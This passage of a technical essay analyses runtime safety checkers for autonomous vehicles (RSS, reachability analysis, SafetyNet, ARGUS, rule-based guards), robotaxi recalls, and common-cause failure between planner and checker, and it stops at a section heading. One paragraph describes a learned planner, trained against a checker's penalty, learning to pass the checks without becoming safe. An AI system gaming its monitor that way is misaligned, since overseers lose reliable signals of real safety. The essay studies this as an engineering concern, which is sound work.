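Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS) comes from Mobileye, a driver-assistance company. In *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017) tried to express the legal duty of care mathematically. RSS aims for a car that never causes a crash. It does not promise that the car will never be in one, because a car in the middle of a busy highway cannot stop the vehicles around it from hitting it, and a rule against ever being in that position would keep it off such roads. This narrows the recognition premise, because an RSS checker is meant to flag only trajectories that end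 in a collision for which the robotaxi would be responsible.

The required RSS gap is the distance the rear car covers while it reacts, perhaps still accelerating, and then brakes, minus the front car's braking distance. It depends heavily on the values the developer chooses.

Let both cars travel at 15 m/s, with a response time of 0.5 seconds, a maximum acceleration of 2 m/s² and front-car braking of up to 8 m/s². During the response time the rear car covers 7.75 meters and reaches 16 m/s. If it then brakes at 4 m/s², it needs another 32 meters to stop. The front car stops in about 14.1 meters, so the required gap is about 25.7 meters. Other assumptions about braking give other answers:

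| Rear car brakes at | Front car brakes at up to | Rear car travels | Front car travels | Required gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 m/s² | 8 m/s² | 39.8 m | 14.1 m | 25.7 m |
| 6 m/s² | 8 m/s² | 29.1 m | 14.1 m | 15.0 m |
| 4 m/s² | 10 m/s² | 39.8 m | 11.3 m | 28.5 m |
| 4 m/s² | no limit | 39.8 m | 0 m | 39.8 m |

The speeds are the same in every row. A checker that assumes braking at 6 m/s² will accept a 16-meter gap, and one that assumes 4 m/s² will reject it. If the developer assumes 6 m/s² but a wet road allows only 4 m/s², a car that follows the rule by keeping exactly the required 15.0 meters can still hit the stopped car in front at about 9 m/s, or 20 miles per hour.

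The proof is short. The formula assumes that the rear car brakes less hard than the front car might, so in the worst case the gap is smallest either at the start or when both cars have stopped. A gap that covers the difference in stopping distances is therefore enough for one episode of braking. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues extend this to a whole trip by induction. Whenever the gap becomes too small, the rear car brakes until it has stopped or the gap is safe again, and once stopped, it may not start until the gap is safe. Each episode ends without a rear-end collision, and the next one begins from a safe gap.

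The proof no longer holds if the front car brakes harder than the developer assumed, and the rear car cannot know how good the front car's brakes are. Assuming a very high limit on the front car's braking covers nearly every case, but it makes the rear car treat moving traffic almost as if it were parked, as in the last row of the table. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues conclude that regulators should set the values, since choosing them is in effect a public decision about what drivers may assume of one another.

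RSS is simple because the checker can apply the formula to each vehicle separately and use the strictest resulting limit, without analyzing all the traffic at once. This works only because the rules never require a car to speed up for one behind it. If they did, the car might have to accelerate and brake at the same time. An engineer can check the proof by hand, although no proof can establish how hard the car will brake on a particular wet street.

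### Checking every position that others could reach

A more general method computes everywhere each road user could be. In *Fail-safe Motion Planning for Online Verification of Autonomous Vehicles Using Convex Optimization*, Pek and Althoff criticize RSS for assuming that other people follow common-sense rules, which they may not do. Their checker takes each object's measured position and speed, including the measurement error, and calculates the set of all positions the object could legally and physically reach in each time interval. If the rectangle representing the car, enlarged to allow for steering errors, never touches these sets, no legal behavior by anyone else can cause a collision.

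These sets grow quickly. A car at 15 m/s that can brake or accelerate at 8 m/s² could be anywhere along an 8-meter stretch after one second and along a 32-meter stretch after two. Over a long planning horizon, the sets can cover the whole road, in which case the checker has to reject every plan.

Pek and Althoff avoid this by verifying only a short part of the plan. They find the latest point on the trajectory from which the car could still escape, whatever other road users legally do, and compute a fail-safe trajectory from there, for example to a standstill in a suitable place. The car may follow the planner's trajectory only up to that point, while the checker looks for a new fail-safe trajectory that starts later. If the checker finds none in time, the car carries out the old one, which is still safe because it allowed for every legal move by other road users. The points from which such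 an escape exists form a recovery region, as the term is used in the Simplex architecture.

The method works however bad the planner is. Pek and Althoff tested it in a BMW 7-series, including with random steering and acceleration inputs. *Using online verification to prevent autonomous vehicles from causing accidents* (Pek, Manzinger and colleagues, 2020) replayed critical situations from real urban traffic with a planner that did not account for other road users, and the car still executed only safe trajectories. *SanDRA* (2025) applies the same kind of check to driving decisions made by a large language model.

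The method is also arguably simple. In *An Online Verification Framework for Motion Planning of Self-driving Vehicles*, Pek, Koschi and Althoff report that prototypes of its modules take only a few thousand lines of code. That is small enough for model checking, a technique that automatically searches a program's possible states for violations of its specification. They also argue for checking plans during the drive because nobody can test every situation in advance. With 20 possible values for each variable, ten other road users and five lanes already give about 10⁸² distinct situations.

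This guarantee also depends on assumptions. In their evaluation, Pek, Koschi and Althoff assume that vehicles accelerate at no more than 8 m/s² and pedestrians at no more than 0.6 m/s². A pedestrian accelerating from rest at 0.6 m/s² moves only 1.2 meters in two seconds, and a child who runs into the street will go farther. The checker also assumes at first that vehicles do not reverse or enter lanes meant for oncoming traffic. It drops either assumption for a vehicle that violates it, but only after the violation has begun. So Pek and Althoff's criticism of RSS also applies, in a weaker form, to their own method.

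In simple car-following, reachability analysis and RSS are nearly the same test. The rearmost position the front car can reach is where it stops after braking as hard as the developer assumed, which is also the position the RSS formula uses. Reachability is more useful at intersections and during evasive maneuvers, where a single distance does not describe the danger. But it requires more computation, and someone still has to choose the limits on what other road users might do.

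### SafetyNet

Proofs cannot show how often real plans break the rules or how many bad plans the rules miss. *SafetyNet* (Vitelli, Chang and colleagues, 2021) describes an early experiment on both questions at Level 5, a self-driving division then part of Toyota's Woven Planet. The team trained a neural network to imitate 300 hours of human driving in Palo Alto and San Francisco and put a rule-based fallback layer behind it.

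SafetyNet's checker tests each trajectory for feasibility, legality and collisions. The feasibility test compares acceleration, jerk (the rate at which acceleration changes), curvature and similar quantities with limits from vehicle tests. The legality test checks whether the trajectory runs a red light or stop sign, violates someone's right of way or leaves the drivable surface. The collision test checks whether the trajectory overlaps with the positions that a prediction module forecasts for other road users. It also checks following distance, the time until a collision at current speeds, and the time gap to the vehicle ahead.

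If a trajectory fails any test, SafetyNet generates alternatives that follow the lane while holding speed, keeping a distance or making an emergency stop. It runs the same tests on these alternatives and picks the passing one closest to the original.

Vitelli and colleagues compared the planner with and without the fallback layer in simulations based on 80 hours of recorded driving that they had kept out of training.

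| Events per 1,000 simulated miles | Planner alone | With fallback layer | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collisions | 91.5 | 4.6 | −95% |
| Close calls | 74.5 | 45.0 | −40% |
| Uncomfortable braking | 312.8 | 24.2 | −92% |
| Passive driving | 213.9 | 277.0 | +29.5% |

A collision here includes coming within 5 centimeters of an obstacle or road boundary. Passive driving means the car is more than 5 m/s slower than the human driver in the recording and has fallen behind that driver's position.

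The most common reasons for rejecting a trajectory included leaving the drivable surface, contact with another road user's predicted position, and too small a gap. Vitelli and colleagues examined the rejected plans by hand and found that the planner cut corners too closely and treated large vehicles like ordinary cars, which had nearly caused it to hit a bus. Simple geometric checks catch such mistakes well. The layer also kept collisions low for planners with less than 50 hours of training data, which drove much worse on their own. This is good evidence for the idea behind Simplex, that the car's safety can depend mostly on the checker even when the planner is poor.

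The remaining 4.6 collisions per 1,000 miles show that the rules did not recognize every dangerous plan in time, or that no good alternative was left. Vitelli and colleagues mostly blame the rules for not limiting how close the car came to the lane boundary and for not fully allowing for forecast errors. In one case, the car had followed an acceptable trajectory close to the dividing line when an oncoming vehicle suddenly changed speed, and the fallback trajectory could not restore a comfortable distance. The reachability method would have allowed for a range of speeds for the oncoming vehicle, but it would also have rejected more plans.

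The team also drove more than 150 miles in downtown San Francisco with human safety drivers. The fallback layer was in control for about 7.9% of the driving time. Even at the collision rate simulated with the fallback layer, 150 miles would produce less than one collision on average. The drives therefore show that the system could handle real streets, but they were too short to show that it was safe.

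The planner got its information about other road users from the car's perception system. The checker appears to have used the same information, since Vitelli and colleagues describe no separate perception for the fallback layer. The simulations could not reveal the danger of sharing this information because they replayed what the perception system had recorded. If the system had missed a pedestrian during the original drive, that pedestrian would not exist in the simulation, so the simulated car could not hit them. The 95% reduction therefore measures how well the rules catch bad plans when the perception system's output is correct.

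### Rules around newer end-to-end models

SafetyNet's planner was learned, but its inputs were an object list and a map, as in a modular stack. More recent experiments attach rules to models that plan from sensor data.

Wang, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *ARGUS*, added a monitor to three end-to-end driving models, including UniAD. The monitor predicts three seconds of motion for the car and everyone around it, enlarges the predicted boxes over time to allow for errors, and checks for overlaps. If it detects a danger in enough recent checks, a rule-based driver takes over until the model's plans are safe again. ARGUS prevented 64% of violations on average.

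Wang and colleagues ran each model twice with the monitor, once using a perception network that works from camera images and once using the simulator's record of the scene. This separates perception errors from everything else. On the benchmark Bench2Drive, UniAD alone had 10.66 collisions per kilometer. ARGUS reduced this to 4.90 with realistic perception and 3.90 with perfect information. Violations of stop signs and red lights fell from 1.51 per kilometer to 0.20 with realistic perception and zero with perfect information.

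The rules thus worked perfectly for stationary signals but not for moving traffic, even when the monitor had the position of every object. Some of the remaining collisions may have happened because the rule-based driver could not escape a danger that the monitor had detected. Others may have come from wrong forecasts. For example, the monitor predicts that pedestrians will keep walking at the same speed in the same direction. Wang and colleagues' formal guarantees for ARGUS require accurate perception and dynamics and cover only a defined set of hazards. Their rule-based driver also uses a braking parameter of 20 m/s², roughly twice what ordinary tires can achieve.

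*Herding End-to-End Autonomous Driving via Neuro-Symbolic Safety Guards* (Patiño Idarraga, Silva and colleagues, 2026) describes a guard that intervenes at a later stage, checking the throttle, brake and steering command just before it reaches the car. The driving model is TransFuser v6, a successor to TransFuser++. The guard uses the model's detected objects, overhead map of the scene and planned waypoints, along with radar returns.

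Five rules turn this information into limits on the command. They cover obstacles on the planned path, the speed limit, red lights, pedestrians, and steering too sharply at speed. Several of them rest on the highest speed from which the car can still stop within a distance $d$ when it brakes at rate $b$:

$$v_{\text{stop}} = \sqrt{2bd}$$

A car that brakes at 4 m/s² and has 20 meters left before a red light can stop in time only if it is traveling at about 12.6 m/s or less. Above that speed, the red-light rule requires it to brake. The obstacle rule uses a stopping margin similar to the RSS distance. The guard then chooses the permitted command closest to the model's own. Because each rule limits either speed or steering, the guard only has to cap those two values, and engineers can trace every correction to the rule that caused it.

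Patiño Idarraga and colleagues tested the guard on Fail2Drive, the benchmark that pairs familiar routes with altered ones. On the altered routes, the success rate rose from 70.7% to 81.3%. Collisions with pedestrians fell from 6.3% of routes to 3.0%, collisions with vehicles from 4.7% to 3.3%, and collisions with fixed parts of the scene from 15.0% to 7.7%. The guard also stopped the car for a painted wall, because one of its rules brakes for any solid radar return on the planned path, whether or not the model recognizes an object there.

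The car also drove too slowly on more routes, up from 72.3% to 92.0%, and ran out of time on more of them. On familiar routes, where the model already drove well, the success rate fell slightly, from 93.3% to 92.3%. When the planner steered into the oncoming lane, the guard could only stop the car, because it could not supply a better path.

The guard's obstacle rule depends partly on the planner's own waypoints, which weakens the claim that the planner can be arbitrarily bad. To avoid braking for parked cars at the roadside, the rule considers only objects near the planned path. It also makes the guard more tolerant by narrowing this corridor when the waypoints suggest that the model is steering around something. If the waypoints bend around an obstacle but the command does not, the rule may check the wrong area.

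*Towards Safer Autonomous Driving in an Open World* (Janssen, Braat and colleagues, 2026) uses richer rules to decide when a learned planner, TransFuser++, should give way to a conventional one. The checker stores the scene in a knowledge graph, a database of objects and the relations between them, such as which lane a car occupies and which intersection it is approaching. It then uses rules to infer who has the right of way, which lines the car may cross, and how risky each object is. Under one rule, the robotaxi loses the right of way if an emergency vehicle is less than 20 meters from the intersection or will probably enter it within ten seconds.

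The checker converts these judgments into a map of risk. For an object that lies $x$ meters ahead or behind and $y$ meters to the side, the risk is

$$A\,\exp\left(-\frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{x^2}{\sigma_x^2}+\frac{y^2}{\sigma_y^2}\right)\right)$$

where $A$ is the height of the risk at the object's center, and $\sigma_x$ and $\sigma_y$ determine how far it spreads along and across the object. The checker adds further risk for lane lines, intersections, forbidden lanes and areas off the road. If the total exceeds 0.7 anywhere on the predicted trajectory, the conventional planner takes over and searches for a low-risk path.

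The test simulated 160 encounters with a car or ambulance that runs a red light. TransFuser++ hit the other vehicle in 48 of them alone and in 5 with the checker. But the conventional planner also steered the car into trees or fences 7 times, which never happened with TransFuser++ alone. Total crashes therefore fell by 75%, from 48 to 12, while Janssen and colleagues report an 89% reduction for vehicle collisions. In this test, TransFuser v6, a better learned planner, was safer without any checker than the older TransFuser++ was with elaborate rules around it. It hit the other vehicle in 8 encounters and nothing else.

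The results also depend on better information than the checker would have on a real road. The simulator directly supplied other vehicles' speeds and lanes, and whether each was an ambulance or an ordinary car. The checker ran slower than real time as well.

### Plans that break no distance rule

All of these checkers mainly test for collisions. In June 2026, Waymo recalled the software on 3,871 robotaxis because the vehicles might drive at speed into freeway construction zones. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), a filing with the US road-safety regulator, describes seven cars that drove between cones into closed lanes because the software failed to recognize the construction zone or wrongly prioritized avoiding other hazards.

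A checker that applies only the basic tests would accept a plan to drive into a closed lane that is smooth, wide and empty. The trajectory is physically feasible, stays on what an old map shows as road, overlaps with nobody's predicted position and has no car ahead to follow too closely. It also avoids the cones if the gap between them is wide enough. The checker might still react later, once workers or equipment came into view, but a car going 29 m/s (about 65 miles per hour) needs more than 100 meters to stop when braking at 4 m/s².

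Other recalls involve similar hazards. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) describes how a Waymo car on a faster road may slow down for a flooded lane but not stop. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* includes a car that slowed to 5 miles per hour for a school bus, then drove on before the bus had retracted its stop arm. Water has no rectangle for the car to collide with in the usual sense, and the car's distance from a school bus may be safe even when passing the bus is illegal and dangerous.

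Catching such plans requires semantic rules, which depend on what things mean as well as where they are. SafetyNet's red-light test is a simple example, and Janssen and colleagues' emergency-vehicle rule is more complicated.

### What semantic rules cost

A rule against entering closed lanes has to define when a lane is closed, which is hard. Cones can block a lane, but they can also line both sides of the only open one, so the checker has to infer from their arrangement where traffic should go. A worker may wave cars into a lane that is normally closed, and Elluswamy's puddle requires an exception to the ban on entering the oncoming lane. Each exception adds another condition and usually something else for the checker to recognize, often with a learned model.

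Rules also affect one another. In the system of Janssen and colleagues, the rule that makes the robotaxi yield to an approaching ambulance has priority 2, but the rule that gives the robotaxi the right of way once it is inside the intersection has priority 3 and takes precedence. This may be sensible, because a car that stops in the middle of an intersection can block the ambulance, but an engineer has to notice the interaction and decide whether it is right in every layout. With a few dozen rules, there are many combinations to examine.

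Verification also gets harder because the goal is less precise. RSS defines "safe" in meters, and a proof connects the rule to the absence of rear-end collisions. The dual-process planner's threshold of 0.7 has no such meaning. Janssen and colleagues chose it by experiment, and engineers could prove that the software switches planners at 0.7 without showing that a trajectory with a risk of 0.6 is safe.

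Semantic rules can still be useful when detection is uncertain. Waymo's remedy for the construction-zone problem includes slowing down when the car detects that it *may* be in such a zone. Lower speed gives the distance rules more time to work, and a false detection causes some delay and perhaps annoys the drivers behind.

A developer could also keep a small, verified set of collision rules and put a larger set of semantic rules above it, much as a nuclear plant has a limitation system above its shutdown system. The safety case could then rely on proof for the collision rules, as long as their assumptions held, but it would need other evidence that the car stays out of closed lanes and floodwater, because the verified rules do not cover those hazards.

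## Whether the checker fails independently of the planner

The independence premise is that the checker and the planner never fail at the same time, or do so too rarely to matter. When they do fail together, even good rules offer no protection. How often this happens depends more on where the checker gets its information than on its rules.

### How often both fail

Dangerous plans get past the checker at a rate of

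$$r = \lambda \times P(\text{checker misses} \mid \text{plan is unsafe})$$

where $\lambda$ is the number of unsafe plans per mile and the second factor is the share of those plans that the checker accepts. If the planner proposes an unsafe plan once every 10,000 miles and the checker misses 1% of them, one unsafe plan gets through per million miles. Not all of these end in a crash, because the planner may correct itself a moment later or the other road user may get out of the way.

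The condition after the vertical bar means that the 1% has to be the miss rate among the unsafe plans this planner produces, and a developer can easily measure something else. For example, engineers might take recorded scenes, draw trajectories through the listed objects, and count how many the checker rejects. That is a fair test of the rules, but it can never include a pedestrian whom the perception software left off the list.

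Suppose that 20% of the planner's unsafe plans come from perception errors of this kind, and that the checker reads the same object list. It then misses all of those plans and 1% of the others:

$$0.20 \times 1 + 0.80 \times 0.01 = 0.208$$

With a miss rate of 20.8%, an unsafe plan gets through every 48,000 miles, about 21 times as often as the test suggested. Even a small inherited share does a lot of damage:

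| Unsafe plans due to inherited perception errors | Checker's miss rate | Miles per unchecked unsafe plan |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.0% | 1,000,000 |
| 1% | 2.0% | 500,000 |
| 5% | 6.0% | 170,000 |
| 20% | 20.8% | 48,000 |
| 50% | 50.5% | 20,000 |

Better rules hardly help at that point, because with a 20% inherited share, even a checker with perfect rules would let an unsafe plan through once every 50,000 miles.

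A planner with better judgment doesn't help much either. In a million miles, the planner in this example produces 100 unsafe plans, 20 from perception errors and 80 from other causes. If retraining removes 72 of the 80, only 28 unsafe plans remain, but the checker still misses the 20 caused by perception errors. Its miss rate rises from 20% to 71% even though the checker hasn't changed. A miss rate measured with one planner is therefore weak evidence of how often the checker will miss unsafe plans from the next.

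The inherited perception error is one kind of common-cause failure. An outdated map can also mislead both the planner and the checker, as can a wrong assumption about how hard the car brakes on a wet road.

Nobody seems to have published the inherited share for a commercial robotaxi. In the ARGUS experiments, perfect information removed about a fifth of the collisions that UniAD still had with the monitor running. This is only a rough hint of the inherited share, because UniAD is a research model tested in a simulator and the figure is a share of the remaining collisions, not of unsafe plans.

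Engineers who model whole systems have to assume what share of failures have a common cause. In *Model-based dependability assessment of fault-tolerant architectures for autonomous driving systems*, Drago, Bondavalli and colleagues (2026) compared four designs for a driverless highway system, two of them with a doer, a checker and a fallback. They assumed that each complex component fails once per 100,000 hours and that one-eighth of failures have a common cause, with 5% and 20% as alternatives. One of the doer/checker/fallback designs came out safest, but the results of such a model depend heavily on the common-cause assumption. At the baseline values, common-cause failures occur about once per 800,000 hours, whereas two given components would fail independently within the same hour about once in 13 billion hours.

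### A checker that may be perfect

When one program fails in some situation, the situation is probably a hard one, so a second program is more likely than usual to fail there too. *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems* (Littlewood and Rushby, 2012) explains that, for this reason, two programs that each fail once in 1,000 demands will generally fail together more than once in a million demands, even if separate teams wrote them. Experiments have repeatedly shown that programs developed independently do not necessarily fail independently.

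Littlewood and Rushby avoid this problem for one kind of system. Their example is the British nuclear plant Sizewell B, where either of two protection systems can shut down the reactor. The primary system had about 100,000 lines of code, too many for anyone to claim it had no faults, so it only had to meet a target of at most one failure per 1,000 demands. The secondary system was hard-wired and much simpler. Littlewood and Rushby call such a channel "possibly perfect" because it may contain no fault that could ever cause a critical failure, and assessors can assign a probability to this.

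Let $p_A$ be the probability that the complex channel fails on a given demand, and $p_B$ the probability that the simple channel is imperfect. If the simple channel is perfect, the system never fails. A system failure therefore requires the complex channel to fail *and* the simple one to be imperfect. Littlewood and Rushby then assume the worst, that an imperfect simple channel fails every time the complex one does. This gives

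$$P(\text{system fails}) \le p_A \times p_B$$

Hard cases rule out multiplying the two channels' failure rates, but $p_B$ is the probability that the simple channel contains a fault, not the rate at which it fails. Whether it contains a fault is fixed by its design and does not change from one demand to the next. A hard demand makes the complex channel more likely to fail, but it gives no information about whether the simple channel has a fault. The bound therefore does not need to assume that the two channels fail independently.

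If a robotaxi produces an unsafe plan every 10,000 miles and there is a 1% chance that its checker is imperfect, the bound is again one missed unsafe plan per million miles. But this bound is now an average over two possibilities. There is a 99% chance that the checker never misses an unsafe plan, and a 1% chance that it may miss as many as one every 10,000 miles. Every car in the fleet runs the same checker, so if one car has the flaw, they all do.

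Littlewood and Rushby add a term $C$ for whatever could defeat both channels at once, such as shared sensors or a mistake in the safety requirements:

$$P(\text{system fails}) \le C + P_A \times P_B$$

$P_A$ and $P_B$ are the assessors' own estimates of the two probabilities. With plausible values of $10^{-3}$ for $P_A$, $10^{-2}$ for $P_B$ and $10^{-5}$ for $C$, the total is $2 \times 10^{-5}$, and half of it comes from $C$. If the assessors could justify $10^{-4}$ for each channel, the product $P_A P_B$ would be $10^{-8}$, and almost all of the total would come from $C$.

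This result is hard to apply to a checker that relies on learned perception, because such a checker is not possibly perfect. *Safety Integrity Framework for Automated Driving* (Werling, Faller et al., 2025) describes the safety method behind BMW's first Level 3 system, which drives in motorway traffic jams at up to 60 kilometers per hour. One example in the paper is a requirement to detect a pedestrian within 50 meters and locate them to within 1 meter. No current perception system meets such a requirement every time, and intensive testing always turns up violations. By Littlewood and Rushby's standard, a single failure in testing disproves the claim of perfection. $P_B$ is then 1, so the bound is no better than $P_A$ alone and the safety case gets no credit for the checker.

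A developer could claim perfection for the rules only, meaning that if the object list is correct, the checker rejects every trajectory that would lead to a collision. A checker of a few thousand lines might well support that claim. But errors in the list would then have to be counted in $C$, and Littlewood and Rushby justify their small value for $C$ on the grounds that the two channels share little or no mechanism. Shared perception is a very large shared mechanism. They mention a 2008 Airbus A330 accident near Learmonth, Australia, caused by a flawed algorithm for filtering sensor data. The aircraft's flight controls were diverse, but that algorithm had no diverse backup.

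### Mobileye's separate perception channels

If the checker cannot be perfect, it should at least fail for different reasons than the planner. Mobileye, the company behind RSS, has built its designs around this idea. Its *Autonomous-Vehicle Safety Demands True Redundancy* (2020) announces two completely separate self-driving systems, one using only cameras and the other only radar and lidar. Each drives its own development car, and the paper says a production car is to combine the two. Many other cars use sensors that complement one another. Such a car may need the camera to recognize an object and the lidar to locate it, so it loses one of those abilities if either sensor fails.

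On its page about safety methodology, Mobileye puts the chance of missing a critical object at the product of the two subsystems' miss probabilities. This is exactly true only if the misses are independent. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues are more careful in the paper that introduced RSS. They consider three subsystems that each decide whether the current situation is dangerous, and the car goes with the majority. Let $p$ be the highest probability with which any one subsystem misses a danger. A second number, $c$, limits how strongly the misses of any two subsystems go together:

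$$P(\text{both miss}) \le c \times P(\text{first misses}) \times P(\text{second misses})$$

If $c$ is 1, two subsystems miss the same danger no more often than independent ones would. If $c$ is 10, they may do so up to ten times as often. The majority misses a danger only when at least two subsystems do. There are three possible pairs, and each pair misses together with probability at most $cp^2$, so

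$$P(\text{majority misses}) \le 3cp^2$$

The same bound holds for false alarms, which Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues call ghosts, so the probability of either error is at most $6cp^2$.

Their target is one dangerous sensing error per billion hours of driving. If $c$ is 1 and each subsystem errs once in 100,000 hours, the bound is $6 \times 10^{-10}$ per hour, which meets the target. Engineers can then test each subsystem separately on something like 100,000 hours of recordings, instead of testing the complete car for a billion hours. Mobileye's more recent criteria, described in *The Mobileye safety methodology for fully autonomous driving* (Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua, 2024), combine a comparison with human drivers and a ban on unreasonable risk.

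Separate tests of the subsystems do not reveal $c$. A developer who knew that $c$ was high could compensate for it. If $c$ were 100, for example, each subsystem would have to err about ten times less often, which would take roughly ten times as much data. But measuring $c$ requires counting joint errors, which should occur less than once in a billion hours if the system is as safe as intended. The bound makes testing feasible only by relying on an assumption about $c$, and that assumption is about as hard to test as the original claim.

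Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues defend the assumption by reasoning about how sensors work. Radar copes well with bad weather but can react to irrelevant metal objects, whereas a camera has the opposite strengths and weaknesses. Fog, heavy rain and snow can make the camera miss real objects, while particles in the air make the lidar detect false ones, called ghosts. They add that frequent ghosts would make the car drive slowly, so an unnecessary emergency stop in fog would not be very dangerous. Their reasoning is plausible, but they give no measured value for $c$.

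### Decisions with more than two options

Majority voting works for yes-or-no questions such as whether to brake. It fails if one subsystem proposes turning left, another turning right and the third going straight, or if all three place the lane slightly differently. For such cases, Mobileye uses a scheme called Primary-Guardian-Fallback. The Primary is a complete driving system that proposes a trajectory. The Guardian only checks whether that trajectory is safe and feasible. If it is not, the car follows the trajectory of the Fallback, a second complete driving system.

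For a yes-or-no decision, this is the same as a majority vote. Suppose the camera is the Primary, the radar is the Guardian and the lidar is the Fallback. If the camera and radar give the same answer, the car acts on it. If they differ, the car follows the lidar, whose answer must match one of the other two.

The scheme also keeps the most useful property of voting, that no single error can cause a failure. The car follows a bad trajectory only if the Primary is wrong and the Guardian accepts it, or if the Guardian rejects the Primary and the Fallback is wrong. In the second case, either the Primary or the Guardian must also have been wrong. Both cases require two errors, so the argument about pairs still applies and still depends on $c$.

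Mobileye could make dangerous misses even rarer by braking whenever any one sensor indicates a need to brake. But with three sensors, that would triple the probability of unnecessary braking, according to Driving Vision News' *Mobileye CEO Presentation “Now. Next. Beyond” / Amnon Shashua @ CES 2025*.

Mobileye's Primary-Guardian-Fallback replaces the simple, verifiable controller in Simplex with a second self-driving system that has its own perception errors. This makes the Fallback more independent but also more complex, so Mobileye has to base its safety argument on measured error rates instead of the proof used in Simplex.

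The logic that chooses between channels can also undo their independence. In 2005, two engines of an Airbus A340 stopped over Europe because their tanks had run empty, although other tanks held plenty of fuel. Littlewood and Rushby report that a faulty control computer had failed to send its commands to the fuel pumps. An independent device monitored the fuel levels, but the aircraft's warning computer ignored its alarm unless both control computers had failed. Littlewood and Rushby think the designers probably wanted to avoid false alarms, since a working control computer had better data. A robotaxi developer might similarly discount a radar warning to reduce phantom braking.

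### Sensors that fail on the same hard scene

Separate sensors observe the same street, so if some scenes are hard for all of them, $c$ can be large even when the sensors share no components.

Suppose that 1% of encounters with pedestrians are hard, perhaps because of heavy spray at night. In a hard encounter, each of three sensors misses the pedestrian with probability 10%, independently of the others. In all other encounters, none of them misses. Each sensor's overall miss rate is then 1 in 1,000. A majority vote misses about one pedestrian in 3,600, because all the misses occur in the hard encounters. If the misses were independent across all encounters, it would miss about one in 330,000. Two given sensors both miss once in 10,000 encounters, compared with once in a million if their misses were independent, so $c$ is 100.

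A test would probably not distinguish these sensors from independent ones. In 1,000 encounters, each sensor would miss about one pedestrian, and there is about a 75% chance that two sensors would never miss the same one.

Werling and colleagues work through a similar test, in which a car brakes if at least two of its three sensors (a camera, a lidar and a radar) detect a pedestrian. In 1,000 encounters the sensors miss 0, 1 and 2 times. Assuming independence, they calculate that the combination misses about one pedestrian in 90,000. Supporting that estimate by testing the car as a black box would take around 100,000 successful stops. They warn that the numbers in their examples are not realistic, and they offer the independence assumption only as a first analysis.

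Their fuller method looks for "coupling factors", conditions that affect several channels at once. They advise including such a factor in the risk model even if it affects each channel only weakly, because the weak effects can still matter for the system as a whole. Rain also has effects beyond perception. It shortens the distance at which the car detects an obstacle and makes the road slippery, so late detection and long braking distances tend to occur together. A model that treats the two as independent underestimates the risk.

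Grouping encounters by driving conditions is probably the right way to deal with the objection. Once engineers separate wet nights from dry afternoons, it is much more reasonable to assume that the checker and planner fail independently within each group, and engineers can collect extra data on the hard group. But this only works for factors that somebody has thought of. It also requires enough encounters in each group, and the number of groups grows quickly as engineers add factors.

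Some hard scenes cause every sensor to fail for the same reason. A child behind a parked van is hidden from both the camera and the lidar, and would stay hidden if more sensors were added to the same roof. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues handle such cases with a driving rule rather than redundancy, requiring the car to drive cautiously near places it cannot see.

There is little public evidence on how often different sensors in production cars miss the same object, so it is hard to say whether $c$ is closer to 1 or to 100. In Fail2Drive, TransFuser++ missed a painted wall despite its lidar, which shows at least that a second sensor helps little if the same network interprets both. A guard that braked for any solid radar return stopped for the wall.

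Analyzing the data differently may therefore matter as much as using a different sensor. Mobileye's camera subsystem, for example, detects vehicles both by recognizing their appearance and by triangulating from several cameras. *Connected Dependability Cage* (2026) goes further, supplementing a set of AI models that vote with a fallback perception path that uses simpler, non-AI algorithms. Such a path is unlikely to share a neural network's failure to recognize an animal or an overturned truck, though fog or a parked van can still hide objects from it.

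Diverse perception can also cause unnecessary stops in ordinary driving. *The Safety Shell* (2023) points out that different perception systems constantly disagree about things that do not matter, and that in one voting-like design these disagreements can trigger the fallback and stop the car. Such stops are likely to be more frequent the more the checker's perception differs from the planner's.

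### What end-to-end training changes

Checkers and planners shared perception before end-to-end training. The checker in SafetyNet appears to have used the same object list as the planner, and Bloomfield and Rushby observe that a guard for a self-driving car can hardly do without some kind of learned perception. In a traditional modular stack, the planner gets its information about other road users only from the object list, so a checker that reads the same list also misses any pedestrian left off it.

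With end-to-end training, the planner can also use information that never reaches the list, so its driving can depend less on the list. It may drive toward a listed obstacle, as TransFuser++ did when vehicles blocked the road. It may also react correctly to something missing from the list, and a checker that uses only the list might then reject a sensible swerve.

But if the trajectory and the object list come from one shared encoder, an object that the encoder fails to represent will be missing from both. Waymo and Nvidia have only partly disclosed the details that determine how far this applies to their layers. Sharing an encoder is a design choice, because a developer can train the planner end to end and still give the checker its own sensors and perception software.

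Shared training data is harder to avoid. Two separate networks that learned from the same fleet's recordings may both perform badly in situations the fleet rarely encountered. Perception networks in modular stacks could have this problem too, but learned planning extends it to judgment. When programmers wrote both the planner and the checker, an error of judgment in one was unlikely to recur in the other. If the planner cut a corner too closely, for example, the checker would apply a plain distance rule. If both have learned from the same driving, the checker may miss the planner's errors. For example, if the recordings contain almost no flooded roads, the planner may drive into the water and a learned checker may not flag the plan. A rule-based checker avoids this problem, but only for hazards that its rules cover.

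End-to-end training also makes the inherited share harder to measure. In a modular stack, engineers can check whether a pedestrian was on the list of detected objects when the planner made its mistake. If so, the planner was at fault. An end-to-end planner may not use that list, so the pedestrian's presence on it no longer shows that the planner was at fault. Look replaced UniAD's planner and kept its perception, but the cause of most collisions was still unclear.

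The planner and checker can also become dependent without sharing any parts. Developers can train a planner by reinforcement learning with a penalty for every plan that the checker would reject. The planner then learns to avoid the mistakes that the checker can catch, so most of the remaining unsafe plans are ones that the checker misses. The car may well be safer as a result, but the checker's miss rate among unsafe plans approaches 100%. The logs would show few interventions whether the planner had become safe or had merely learned to pass the checks. To tell which has happened, developers need a test that was not used in training.

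## Whether a safe fallback action is always available

When a checker rejects a trajectory, the moving car needs a substitute. The availability premise is that a safe one always exists. In most designs, the car brakes, or brakes and then pulls over. This usually works, but stopping can itself be dangerous.

### When stopping is dangerous

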